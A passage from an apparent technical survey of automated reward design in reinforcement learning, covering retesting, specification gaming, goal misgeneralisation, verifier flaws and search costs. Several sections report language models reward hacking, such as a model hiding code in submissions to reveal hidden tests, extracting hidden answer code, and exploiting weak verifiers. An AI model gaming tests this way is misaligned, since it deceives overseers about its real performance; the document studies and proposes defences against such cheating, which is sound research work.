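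More recent results on language models are mixed. A model is reward hacking when it raises its reward without doing the intended task. In the coding tasks of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), visible hacking appeared only above a certain model size, once models had also learned to predict what the automatic evaluator would accept. This resembles the sudden changes Pan and colleagues found. *Countdown-Code* (2026) followed models of three to eight billion parameters during training. In two of them, cheating began when the true reward stopped rising, and in two others when it fell.

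Other results suggest the opposite, that more capable models hack less. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models hacked less, although a model with 32 billion parameters still hacked 11.9% of the time under the better of two reward designs. *SpecBench* (2026) measured how much worse coding agents did on hidden tests than on visible ones. Stronger models tended to have smaller gaps, but none had a gap of zero. *EvilGenie* (2025) found no significant trend in hacking over time, but among Anthropic's reasoning models, hacking tended to fall as capability rose.

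SpecBench and EvilGenie test the effect that Pan and colleagues described only indirectly, because they compare finished models from different developers, who may have trained the newer ones not to cheat. Pan and colleagues isolated the effect better by keeping the reward the same and changing the agent, but their networks were tiny by current standards. The evidence shows that changing the learner can raise or lower the task return, sometimes abruptly, so the old learner's score is a poor predictor of the new learner's. It does not support a general rule that more capable learners do worse on the true task.

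### What to test again

The tests a designer needs depend on what has changed since the search:

| What changed | What might have gone wrong | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the designer deploys the winning policy | Its test episodes were lucky | The same policy on new episodes |
| The seed | The first training run was lucky | Several new policies trained on the same reward |
| The training budget | Longer training finds an exploit, or a shorter run doesn't learn the task | The task return at several points during the new run |
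| The algorithm, its settings or the network size | The old winner now fails, or another candidate is better | The winner and several runners-up with the new learner |
| The environment | There is a new exploit, or the layout is harder | The old policy in the new environment, and a new policy trained there |

Even potential-based shaping has to be rechecked when the discount factor changes. Suppose the designer of the corridor uses a potential of 5 in cell 5 and hard-codes the bonus using γ = 0.99. If someone later lowers the learner's discount factor to 0.98, looping forever is worth more than walking to the goal (about 1.16 against 0.88), as it was when the programmer left out the discount. The designer can prevent this by having the code calculate the bonus from the learner's current discount factor.

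*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves a related result for a wide class of methods that infer rewards from observed behaviour. A reward inferred under one discount factor is not guaranteed to remain accurate under another, even if the two are very close. The same holds for a small change in how the environment responds to actions.

A change in the environment can also ruin a reward selected by task performance. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes a search over twelve settings that controlled an agent's innate drives. The researchers then retrained agents on the chosen reward in an environment with one extra action, which reset the agent's needs without penalty. Learning collapsed, and the agents did worse than agents trained only on the task reward. In the researchers' earlier work with a hand-designed reward, agents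 kept using a similar action even though solving the task would have earned them more. The problem could therefore be found only by training an agent, not by calculating the optimal policy.

If the designer expects the learner to change, they can include several learners in the original search and choose the reward with the best average score. In Hungry Thirsty, the two rewards that tied at γ = 0.99 had very different averages over the three discount factors, about 102,000 for the first and 64,000 for the second. The designer could also rank rewards by their worst score, which would favour a reward that works acceptably with every learner over one that excels with some but is useless with others.

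Neither rule covers learners outside the test. Booth and colleagues suggest searching for the reward and the learner's settings together. Automated systems usually choose the reward first and then tune the rest, so they evaluate every later setting with a reward chosen for the first one. A new algorithm may look worse than the old one only because the reward suits the old one better.

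## What can the unshaped return fail to measure?

A policy can achieve a high task return in every retest and still fail to meet the intended objective. It may do the task in an unacceptable way, get the return without doing the task, or do the task only under test conditions.

### Safety and manner of movement

Some goals, such as making a four-legged robot walk with a "nice" gait, are hard to write as a score. Zhang and colleagues cite this as a limitation of ORSO, which needs a task reward to compare candidate reward functions. The task rewards in their running experiments favour speed and don't account for upright posture or smooth movement. If a penalty for jerky movement reduces the policy's running speed, a candidate with the penalty scores lower than the same candidate without it.

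On a real robot, such a penalty can decide whether the robot moves at all. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, used Eureka's search to train policies in simulation and then ran them on a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot. The task was to run forward at 2 metres per second. At each step, the task score was

exp(−(v − 2)² / 0.25)

where v is the forward speed. The score is 1 at exactly 2 metres per second and lower at any other speed, however the robot moves its legs. A simulated robot can often raise such a score by overstraining its motors or moving unnaturally, so Ma and colleagues expected the search to favour rewards without safety terms.

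To test this, they compared two prompts for GPT-4. One described only the task. The other explained that the policy would run on a real robot and asked for a steady, level torso at a height of 0.34, smooth leg movements, and joints kept within their limits.

| Prompt | Speed in simulation (m/s) | Speed on the real robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 1.83 ± 0.05 | 0 |
| Task and safety instructions | 1.70 ± 0.11 | 1.21 ± 0.39 |

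At these average simulated speeds, the task score is about 0.89 for the first policy and 0.70 for the second, so an outer loop would pick the first. Under that policy, the simulated robot dragged three of its feet and a hip along the ground, and the real robot fell on its face at the starting line.

The reward behind the failed policy did penalise abrupt changes of action and rotation of the body, but a robot can avoid both while dragging a hip. The reward from the safety prompt multiplied five factors, for speed, torso height, orientation, joint limits and smoothness. If the torso sags by 0.14, the height factor halves, which halves the whole reward. A joint beyond its limit reduces the reward to zero, and extra speed can't make up for either fault.

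The real robot's physics also differ from the simulated one's, so the omitted gait may not explain the whole failure. But the policy from the safety prompt ran despite the same difference.

The safety instructions changed the proposer and left the task score as it was. The search could still gain by weakening the safety terms in later rounds, and only the prompt discouraged this. A designer could instead put the limits into the outer loop:

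chosen f = arg max J(A(f)), over all f whose policy stays within the limits

The limits might cover torso height and motor torque, for example. Ma and colleagues warn that a safety penalty added to the reward afterwards may outweigh everything else and make the robot too cautious. A limit in the outer loop carries less of this risk, because a robot that stands still meets every limit but has a low task return. But the limits protect only the qualities the designer thought to include, so a policy could respect limits on height and torque and still scratch the floor.

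Tests on the real robot can reveal faults that the designer didn't foresee. Ma and colleagues then trained 16 policies with the safety reward, each in simulations that varied properties such as friction and mass over a different range. Because each policy had trained under its own conditions, the simulated scores were not comparable, so the team ran all 16 on the robot. The average speed was 1.66 metres per second, compared with 1.32 for a human-designed reward and set of ranges. But real tests can be dangerous. In each of two variants that gave GPT-4 poor guidance on the ranges, 15 of the 16 policies moved jerkily and dangerously, and many of these tests immediately triggered the motors' power cut-off.

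Watching videos of the policies is safer, and a person may notice an ugly gait without having defined one. Zhang and colleagues suggest building such judgements into the search by learning a task reward from people's preferences, or by using a vision-language model as the evaluator. Either would give the outer loop an imperfect score for a "nice" gait. The person can also be wrong. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent trained on human feedback to grasp an object. The agent learned to hover between the camera and the object, which made it look as if it was holding the object.

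### Scores that an agent can get by cheating

An agent trained to grasp objects earned approval without grasping anything. Krakovna and colleagues collected around 60 cases in which an agent met the stated objective but not the intended one. In one, an agent was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but its reward measured the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block upside down instead. In another, a simulated robot hooked its legs together and slid along the ground instead of walking.

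An outer loop that used block height as its task return would not have caught the first exploit. Suppose one candidate rewards gripping the red block and another rewards the height of its bottom face. The height reward soon produces a policy that flips the block every time. The grip reward may produce a policy that picks the block up but often drops it, and so gets a lower task return. The outer loop keeps the height reward, because flipping the block raises both the shaped reward and the task return.

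A measurement of a finished language model gives an idea of how large the effect on a score can be. METR (2026), an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI models, measured the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon depends heavily on how METR counts these attempts:

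| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discard | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as successes | over 270 | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. All three also depend on METR's ability to detect cheating, since undetected cheating counts as a success under every rule.

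The figures show a flaw in scoring, not a failed reward search, because nobody was choosing between rewards here. But a search that relied on such a score would have the same flaw. The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest for the same model and the same attempts, so a policy that cheats could easily score higher than a more capable one that doesn't.

### What happens when a flawed check is the reward

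Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program to check a language model's answers and rewards the answers that pass. DERL's outcome reward for mathematics is an example. If the designer also uses the check as the task return, the check's flaws affect both the inner and outer loops.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, tested such a flaw with logic puzzles about trains. In a simple puzzle, train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. The model has to find a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A weak checker only tests whether the answer gives the right direction for each train in the puzzle, so a list of the eastbound trains also passes. A stricter checker renames the trains but leaves their cars unchanged. The rule still passes, but the list fails because it uses the old names.

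Helff and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, one with each checker. With the weak checker, a gap between the two checkers' scores appeared partway through training and kept growing. With the strict checker, it stayed near zero. An outer loop that used the weak checker would have counted the growing number of lists as progress.

They also tested finished models. The GPT-5 family and Olmo 3, which were trained with RLVR, produced 498 such shortcuts, while the models without RLVR produced none. These models differ in many other ways, so the training experiment is stronger evidence about the cause. Only 40 of the shortcuts came from the easier half of the puzzles, which suggests that a designer who compares candidates on easy tasks may see little of the problem. All the puzzles were of one kind, so other tasks may give different results.

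Weak tests did much less harm in an experiment on ordinary programming problems. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 short Python tasks. The reward came either from the original tests, about three per task, or from a newer set of about 105 per task. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points, but on new problems the model trained with the newer tests led by only 0.20 points, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.75 points.

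Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the newer ones, and confirmed that about 48% were wrong. These wrong programs did not become more common during training, and the untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs. The model therefore did not seem to learn to exploit the original tests.

The results probably differ partly because the shortcut in the train puzzles works on every puzzle, so each success makes the model more likely to use it again. By contrast, a wrong program that happens to pass three tests is usually no use on another task. Zhang's models were also small and trained for only 400 steps. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes the continuing dispute over whether RLVR usually amplifies a checker's errors.

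Even errors that do little harm to training can affect selection. If the weak tests raised every candidate's score by 8.37 points, the ranking would stay the same. But if one candidate produced more false passes than another, the difference could outweigh a real improvement. In DERL's mathematics tests, the improvement was only a few points.

False credit can also grow during training when the checker is a language model. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a small model, GPT-4o-mini, to grade answers against lists of criteria. It then checked the criteria that the grader had newly begun to credit against the decisions of a reference panel. The share of these new credits that were wrong rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science.

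### Hidden tests and better checks

The usual remedy is to score policies on tests that the learner never uses. In the coding experiments of *Countdown-Code*, at most three tests per problem are visible and the rest are hidden. A program that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones may be an honest mistake rather than cheating, as the researchers point out. Either one lowers the policy's score, so the outer loop doesn't have to distinguish them. But the designer needs to know the cause before changing the reward, because a penalty for cheating won't correct a misunderstanding of the task.

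Hidden tests work only as long as the agent can't reach them, and GPT-5.6 Sol revealed some. The tests can also contain errors. In Zhang's audit, about half of the programs that failed the stronger tests had no confirmed fault, so a larger test set may penalise some correct programs.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) offers a more direct way to detect cheating. It alters coding tasks so that no honest solution can pass, so every pass is a cheat. Frontier models cheated often, and stronger models generally cheated more, in contrast to the trends in SpecBench and EvilGenie. A designer could add some impossible tasks to the outer loop and reject any policy that passes them. This would catch policies that tamper with tests, but not policies that write incorrect programs whose errors the tests miss.

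A designer can also look for flaws before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tests the checker by giving it many faulty answers and recording which it accepts. Zhang took 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones. The counts predicted fairly well which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Both methods can miss an exploit that appears only after training.

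Capping the score can help if a designer knows that a measurement is unreliable at extreme values. In DrEureka's second task, a robot hand had to keep turning a cube, and the simulator sometimes reported impossibly high speeds. Ma and colleagues gave no extra score for speeds above 0.25 radians per second, so these errors could add little to the score. But the capped score can't distinguish a fast policy from an adequate one.

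Some errors cannot be detected from the scores. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that, in the setting it studies, even a complete record of training does not help detect wrong answers that the checker accepted, so someone has to judge a sample of the answers by another method. The paper proposes using these judgements to correct the training, which reduced cheating and increased the number of correct answers in its simple test problems. A designer could use a similar sample to check the final candidates in a reward search, but a small sample will probably miss a rare exploit.

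### Behaviour outside the test conditions

A policy may also do the task as intended in every test episode but pursue a different goal when conditions change. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives the only reward, which is 10, and ends the episode.

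In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random. The agent could still avoid the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that the agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but acts as if it had a different goal.

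The reward had no flaw, unlike the one based on the Lego block's height. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the agent scored poorly on the same reward it had been trained on. But on the training levels, a policy that seeks the coin and one that just runs right have the same task return, so even a million test episodes on those levels would not distinguish them. A small shaped reward for each step to the right would speed up learning and lead to a perfect task return on those levels, so the outer loop would not reject it.

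Another of their experiments shows how a sensible shaped reward could cause the same problem. The agent moves through a maze, collects keys and gets a reward for each chest it opens, which uses up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent often collected all the keys before opening the last chests, even though the extra keys were useless. It had trained only on the reward for chests. Adding a shaped reward for keys would probably strengthen this habit, and the outer loop would not detect it in mazes where keys are scarce.

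Even in a test with moved coins, an agent that runs right will often hit the coin on the way, so getting the coin is not clear evidence that the agent was seeking it. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels with random coin positions, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

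### Varying the environment

The main remedy is to vary the training levels. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of them, the agent was much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level could find them anywhere in the level, so full randomisation was not necessary. Varying the location helped less in a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, where the agent had to find cheese that was always in or near the top right corner. The agent continued to rely on location until the region containing the cheese was quite large.

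A small share of varied levels may be enough for training but too little for choosing between candidates. Suppose one policy always gets the coin, and another runs right and gets a moved coin 55.5% of the time. If 2% of the test levels have moved coins, their success rates differ by only

0.02 × (100 − 55.5) ≈ 0.9 percentage points

In 100 episodes, the designer would expect only two such levels. If every test level has a moved coin, the difference is 44.5 points and 100 episodes are plenty. The designer should report the score on unusual levels separately instead of averaging it with the rest. The training levels need to vary too. Otherwise, every candidate may produce a policy that runs to the right, and the outer loop will have nothing better to choose.

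*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a way to make better use of rare levels in training. The method favours levels where the agent has high regret, meaning that its return falls far short of the best possible one. An agent that heads for the usual corner has high regret wherever the cheese is somewhere else, so it trains on more of those levels. In one maze task, the method worked when only 1% of the original levels could distinguish the two goals, while ordinary random sampling failed. In the keys and chests task, however, the method failed to favour the useful levels with one way of estimating regret.

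Random variation and regret both depend on having levels that differ in the relevant way. Watching the agent has the same limit, since a video of CoinRun's training levels shows the agent getting the coin every time.

The designer also has to decide what the agent should do when features that appeared together in training appear separately. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training reward had never distinguished colour from shape, so it did not determine which choice was correct. A designer who wanted the agent to reach lines would need to test it with a red line and a yellow gem, but might not think to include them after seeing only yellow lines.

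## What does it cost to train and test every candidate?

New seeds, other learners and unusual test levels make a winner's score easier to trust, but each adds policies to train or episodes to run. The cost of a search, counted in environment steps (single actions by the agent), is

steps = R × K × S × (T + E × L) + final run

Here R is the number of rounds, K is the number of candidates per round, and S is the number of seeds, or policies trained per candidate. Each policy trains for T steps and is then tested for E episodes of L steps. The optional final run trains a new policy on the winning reward.

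In the maze, an episode lasts up to 200 steps. Five rounds of 16 candidates with three seeds each make 240 policies. If each policy trains for a million steps and runs 100 test episodes, the search takes up to 240 × 1,020,000 steps, or about 245 million. The final run brings the total to about 246 million. Training once on a reward the designer guessed would take 1 million steps.

### Steps, computing and waiting

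Adding machines can shorten the designer's wait, but it doesn't change the total amount of computing. On one machine, this search takes about 241 times as long as a single run. If each run needs one machine, 48 machines can train every policy in a round at once, which reduces the wait to five run lengths for the rounds and one for the final run. A 49th machine wouldn't shorten the wait further, because each round needs the scores from the previous one before it can start.

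Elapsed time can therefore hide a large difference in computing. Zhang and colleagues estimated how long it took to match the human-designed rewards when they trained every candidate in full. With up to eight GPUs (the processors that do most machine-learning computation) running in parallel, this took about as long as their own method, which trains weak candidates less, took on one GPU. Training every candidate in full thus used up to about eight times as much computing in a similar amount of time.

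On a physical robot, taking the steps is the main burden. A robot that takes 20 actions a second needs about 14 hours for a million steps and 142 days for 246 million, not counting repairs or the time to return it to the start. Sixteen robots would finish the 246 million in about nine days, but they would take the same total number of steps and probably fall about as often. Simulators avoid most of this. Ma and colleagues used one that runs on GPUs and can make training up to a thousand times faster. In DrEureka, only the finished policies ran on the real robot, so the training steps in the formula were simulated.

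### Three published searches

The table applies the formula to three systems. Faust and colleagues built AutoRL, which searches for better weights on the terms of an existing reward. They ran it with PPO and with SAC (soft actor-critic), another standard algorithm. All three systems trained one policy per candidate during the search, so S is 1.

| Search | Policies trained | Length of each run | Search total | Final training | Elapsed time |
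|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRL with SAC | up to 1,000 | 2 million steps | 2 billion steps | none, keeps the best policy | about 10 run lengths on 100 workers |
| AutoRL with PPO, Ant or Walker | up to 1,000 | 19.8 million steps | 19.8 billion steps | none, keeps the best policy | about 10 run lengths on 100 workers |
| AutoRL with PPO, Humanoid or Standup | up to 1,000 | 158.4 million steps | 158 billion steps | none, keeps the best policy | about 10 run lengths on 100 workers |
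| Eureka, one task | up to 400 (5 searches × 5 rounds × 16) | one PPO run | 400 runs | 5 runs | under a day per search on 8 GPUs |
| DERL on ALFWorld | up to 128 (16 rounds × 8) | 40 epochs | 5,120 epochs | 100 epochs | about 740 epochs, with 8 runs in parallel |

The totals leave out testing, which took far fewer steps than training. AutoRL scored each policy over 50 episodes. At the benchmark's limit of 1,000 steps per episode, that is 50,000 steps, or 2.5% of a SAC training run.

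Using more machines in parallel can make AutoRL's search worse. AutoRL has no fixed rounds. When one agent finishes, AutoRL uses its score to help choose the reward for the next. With 1,000 workers instead of 100, the whole search would take no longer than one run, but AutoRL would have to choose every candidate at random because no agent would have finished before the others started.

Ma and colleagues ran all their experiments on one machine with eight A100 GPUs. Running five searches for a task one after another would take less than five days, or at most 40 GPU-days. They note that four older V100 GPUs would also be enough, since a search trains at most 16 policies at a time and each needs up to 8 GB of memory.

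Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, a retitled version of the DERL paper, give the most detailed account of costs. Their own formula multiplies the candidates per round by the number of rounds and the cost of one run, then adds the final run. For ALFWorld this gives

8 × 16 × 40 + 100 = 5,220 epochs

or about 52 times the final run alone. They measured one round at 7.3 × 10^19 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on a computer), so 16 rounds take about 1.2 × 10^21. At the same rate per epoch, the final run would take about 2.3 × 10^19, or 2% of that.

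The figure of 128 runs is a maximum, because DERL immediately stops any run whose reward formula fails to execute. The estimate also assumes that every run takes the same amount of computing, but some rewards teach a language model to write longer answers, so each epoch takes more. For mathematics, Cheng and colleagues therefore stopped a run once it had used about 1.3 times as much computing as training on the outcome reward. A round also lasts as long as its slowest run.

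### The price of precision

Testing becomes expensive when candidates are close. If two policies succeed with probabilities p and q, the number of test episodes that each needs is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, so two equally good policies will appear to differ in 5% of such tests. The 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%, which means the test has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

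| Success rates to tell apart | Test episodes per policy |
|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | 90 |
| 50% and 60% | 384 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,560 |
| 50% and 51% | 39,200 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many episodes. At 1,000 steps each, 1,560 episodes take 1.56 million steps, nearly as many as AutoRL's SAC agents used for training. AutoRL scores distance or height instead of success, so the number of episodes it would need depends on how much those scores vary. The 5% level applies only to a single pair of candidates chosen in advance. Sixteen candidates make 120 pairs, and keeping the chance of any false difference among them below 5% would raise the 1,560 episodes to about 3,800.

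A designer who only has to choose between policies needs fewer test episodes. With 100 episodes each, the 55% policy scores higher than the 50% one about 76% of the time, and with 540 episodes each, about 95% of the time. Choosing the wrong one loses five percentage points, which may matter less than the resources needed for the extra tests.

More episodes do nothing about the variation between training seeds. If v is the variance of the true success rate from seed to seed, the variance of a candidate's measured score is about

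(v + 0.25/E) / S

when the success rate is near one half. Suppose that success rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.10. One policy tested for 100 episodes measures its reward's average success rate with a standard error of 0.112. Raising the number of episodes to 1,560 lowers this only to 0.101. To separate a reward that averages 50% from one that averages 55%, at the same level and power as before, the designer would need about 63 seeds for each reward, even with perfect tests. AutoRL's entire budget of 1,000 agents would cover fewer than 16 candidates.

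Zhang and colleagues' results show the same problem on a real benchmark. To check their method's choices, they took 96 rewards for a running four-legged "ant" and trained five policies on each, one per seed, for 480 in all. The best reward scored 10.24 ± 0.36 and the second 10.01 ± 0.63 (95% confidence intervals). The intervals for each of the next ten rewards overlapped with the best one's. Confirming the gap of 0.23 between the top two would take 50 to 100 seeds for each, depending on how the intervals were calculated. But more than two dozen rewards scored below 5, and five seeds were plenty to rule those out. A designer who mainly wants protection from bad rewards may not need more precision than that.

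### What else the budget could buy

The simplest alternative is to train for longer on the task reward. In the maze where random movement finds the exit about once in a million episodes, 246 million steps allow about 1.2 million episodes, which give a 69% chance of reaching the exit at least once. If reaching the exit took 12 exact moves instead of 10, the chance would be about 7%. Longer training is therefore a serious alternative only when the agent already earns the task reward occasionally.

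On ALFWorld, the outcome reward alone was enough to teach the agent most familiar tasks. That baseline trained for 150 epochs. DERL's final run took 100 epochs, but with the search included, DERL used about 35 times as much training as the baseline. Cheng and colleagues gave the final policies no more training than the baselines, which is a fair way to compare the rewards. But this doesn't show whether the search was a better use of the computing, because they didn't train an agent on the outcome reward with the whole budget.

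The budget could also be used to train more seeds on one reward. If success rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.10, the best of 16 policies trained on the same reward will score about 0.18 above the average, provided the tests are accurate. A search that deploys its best policy benefits similarly from lucky training runs, so comparing it with a single run on the task reward overstates the benefit of searching. Eureka and DERL avoid this by training again on the winning reward.

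Faust and colleagues compared AutoRL, which searches over rewards, with a search that kept the standard reward and tuned the learner's settings. Both searches had the same training budget and picked the best of many trials. With SAC, AutoRL did better on all four tasks, with a 489% improvement on Humanoid. With PPO, it did better on Walker and Humanoid but not on Ant or Standup. Tuning either the reward or the settings beat leaving both at their defaults.

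The reward search was easier because AutoRL had only three or four reward weights to choose, while the rival search had seven settings for SAC and 11 for PPO. An even grid of 1,000 trials allows between five and six values for each of four weights, but fewer than two for each of 11 settings. This difference may have helped the reward search, but it can't be the whole explanation, since tuning the settings did relatively better with PPO, which had more of them. Faust and colleagues call for a deeper analysis. They did not report a search that divided the budget between reward weights and settings or tuned both together.

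DERL's comparison of proposers on GSM8K also used equal budgets, with 56 policies for each proposer. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from training the proposer and not from the extra search budget. That is reasonable as a comparison between proposers, but the outcome reward's score came from ordinary training runs, with no search over settings or seeds. The experiment therefore can't show how much of DERL's 3.4-point lead over the outcome reward could have been achieved with the same compute and an unchanged reward. It also didn't cover ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, where DERL gained most.

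Neither experiment measures human design time. People wrote both the terms that AutoRL reweights and DERL's primitives. Ma and colleagues compare Eureka with finished human rewards, without counting the hours or trial runs that went into them. A person with an hour and four training runs might do worse than a search with 400 runs, but the result might be different if the same person had a week and 400 runs.

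The budget could be split between writing a reward by hand and searching for a better one. On several of the two-handed tasks, Ma and colleagues replaced Eureka's first round with the human reward and let GPT-4 improve it from there. The resulting rewards beat both the human reward and ordinary Eureka on every task they tried, including those where the human reward was poor. They suggest that people are good at knowing which quantities matter for a task but less good at combining them into a reward. If that is right, spending an hour writing a first candidate may improve the final reward more than another round of 16 training runs, though nobody has compared the two at equal cost.

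## Do cheaper tests weaken the protection?

A search that gives every candidate a full training run, as Eureka does, uses most of its compute on rewards it rejects. Other searches use less compute by testing candidates after less training, or after none. They then have to predict the fully trained policy's task return from a proxy, such as its task return early in training or the candidate reward's resemblance to the task reward. A candidate may do well on this new proxy and badly on the task.

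If a low-compute test passes a bad reward, a full run later in the search can still expose the fault, but the search usually doesn't return to a good reward that the test dropped.

### Giving promising candidates more training

ORSO, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, divides training into short slices and decides after each one which candidate to train next:

1. GPT-4 writes a set of reward programs. ORSO runs a random policy on each and replaces any program that crashes or returns infinite or undefined values.
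2. ORSO creates one untrained policy for each reward.
3. It picks a candidate and trains that candidate's policy for about 1% of a normal run.
4. It measures the policy's task return and updates the candidate's record.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the budget runs out, then returns the policy with the highest task return, along with its reward.

If one candidate reward receives a full run's worth of training before the budget runs out, GPT-4 writes a new set. Half of the new rewards are revisions of the best one so far, and half are written from scratch in case the best one is a poor starting point.

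Step 3 resembles the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler divides a fixed number of plays among slot machines with unknown average payouts. In the ordinary version, each machine's average stays the same, so every play improves the gambler's estimate of it. But a policy changes whenever ORSO trains it, so its early scores become outdated and its later scores depend on how much training ORSO gives it. A rule that mostly picks the reward with the best average score can therefore settle on one whose policy improves quickly and then stops improving.

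Zhang and colleagues got their best results with regret balancing, using a version that Chris Dann and colleagues published in 2024. Nobody can measure a policy's regret, its shortfall from the best possible return, because nobody knows that return. The method therefore keeps a guess, d, at how fast each candidate's regret builds up. If a candidate has had n slices, its estimated total regret is

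d × √n

All candidates start with the same small d, and ORSO always trains the one with the lowest estimate. After each slice, it checks whether d is too small for that candidate:

average score + d/√n + noise allowance < best rival's average − rival's noise allowance

If this holds, the candidate is further behind than its d allows, and ORSO doubles d. Because the estimate grows with the square root of n, a candidate with twice the d of another gets about a quarter as many slices. So weak candidates get less and less training, but ORSO never drops them completely within a set.

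The experiments covered six simulated tasks, with sets of 4, 8 and 16 candidates and budgets of 5, 10 and 15 baseline runs (one baseline run is the training a policy gets on the human-designed reward). At the largest budget, ORSO's task return was on average 56% higher than that of a search that trained each candidate in full. With 10 or more baseline runs, ORSO also beat the human-designed rewards on average. Zhang and colleagues used the length of one training iteration to estimate that ORSO needs up to eight times fewer GPUs for the same speed.

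A harder test used 96 candidate rewards for the running ant and a budget of 15 normal training runs. Splitting this equally would have given each candidate 16% of a run. Regret balancing still found good rewards, including those that ranked first, fifth and eighth when Zhang and colleagues later trained all 96 in full. The rewards chosen by the simpler bandit rules did not beat the human-designed reward on average.

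### A reward that starts slowly

ORSO's theoretical guarantee assumes that one candidate leads throughout, meaning that its total score after any given number of slices is at least as high as every rival's after the same number. The leader can therefore start slowly only if every rival starts at least as slowly. Its average score must also never fall. Under these conditions, ORSO's regret is comparable to that of training the leader alone.

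Suppose a search has two candidates, Fast and Slow. The policy trained on Fast scores 0.5 after every slice. The policy trained on Slow scores 0 after each of its first four slices and 0.9 after every later one.

| Slices given to each | Fast: latest score | Slow: latest score | Fast: total so far | Slow: total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
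| 9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |

Fast has the higher total until the ninth slice and Slow has it afterwards, so neither leads throughout and the guarantee doesn't apply.

If the search alternated between the two, Slow would reach 0.9 on the tenth slice overall. Regret balancing takes longer. With a starting d of 0.5 and no allowance for noise, Slow fails the check after its second slice. Its d doubles to 1, and from then on Fast gets four times as many slices. Slow's fifth slice is then the 21st of the search (if ties go to the candidate with less training). A designer with a budget of 20 slices would therefore get a policy that scores 0.5, instead of the one scoring 0.9 that alternating would have produced. A rule that always trained the candidate with the higher average would never train Slow for long enough to reach 0.9, however large the budget.

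Regret balancing spent only four of the 20 slices on Slow, which would have been the right allocation if Slow had stayed at 0. After four slices, the scores are the same whether Slow later improves or stays at 0, so no allocation rule can distinguish the two cases from scores alone.

ORSO still scores policies by task return, but it forecasts from partial runs which reward will do best. The policy it returns has passed the same test as in a full search, and a policy that loops in the corridor still scores zero. The protection against bad policies therefore remains, but the search may miss the best reward. The reward that ORSO returns calls for more caution than the policy, because ORSO may have selected it after less than a full run, as could happen with candidate A in the corridor.

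### Screening in stages

Another way to save training is to put all candidates through a very cheap test, improve them, and keep the expensive test for the end. Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *EvoNav*, apply this to a robot that has to cross a 12-metre square among up to 20 walking people. A language model writes and revises the rewards in three stages:

| Stage | Rounds of eight candidates | Test |
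|---|---|---|
| Rules | 10 | Compare the reward with a fixed ranking of recorded journeys |
| Short runs | 16 | Train a small policy for 8,000 steps |
| Full runs | 3 | Train the full policy for 10 million steps |

The first stage involves no training. It uses 100 recorded scenes, each with ten journeys by the robot. Fixed rules rank the ten journeys by whether the robot succeeded, how far it progressed and whether it hit anyone. The candidate reward also ranks them, by the total reward each journey would have earned. The candidate's score is the average rank correlation between the two rankings, which takes minutes to compute on an ordinary processor.

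The 128 short runs also take little compute, about a million steps altogether, or a tenth of a single full run. EvoNav used 9.2 GPU-hours in total. CARD, which also searches with a language model but fully trains every candidate that passes a filter, used 36. EvoNav's robot reached its goal in 93.2% of episodes, compared with 91.4% for CARD, 86.7% for Eureka and 89.4% for a hand-designed reward.

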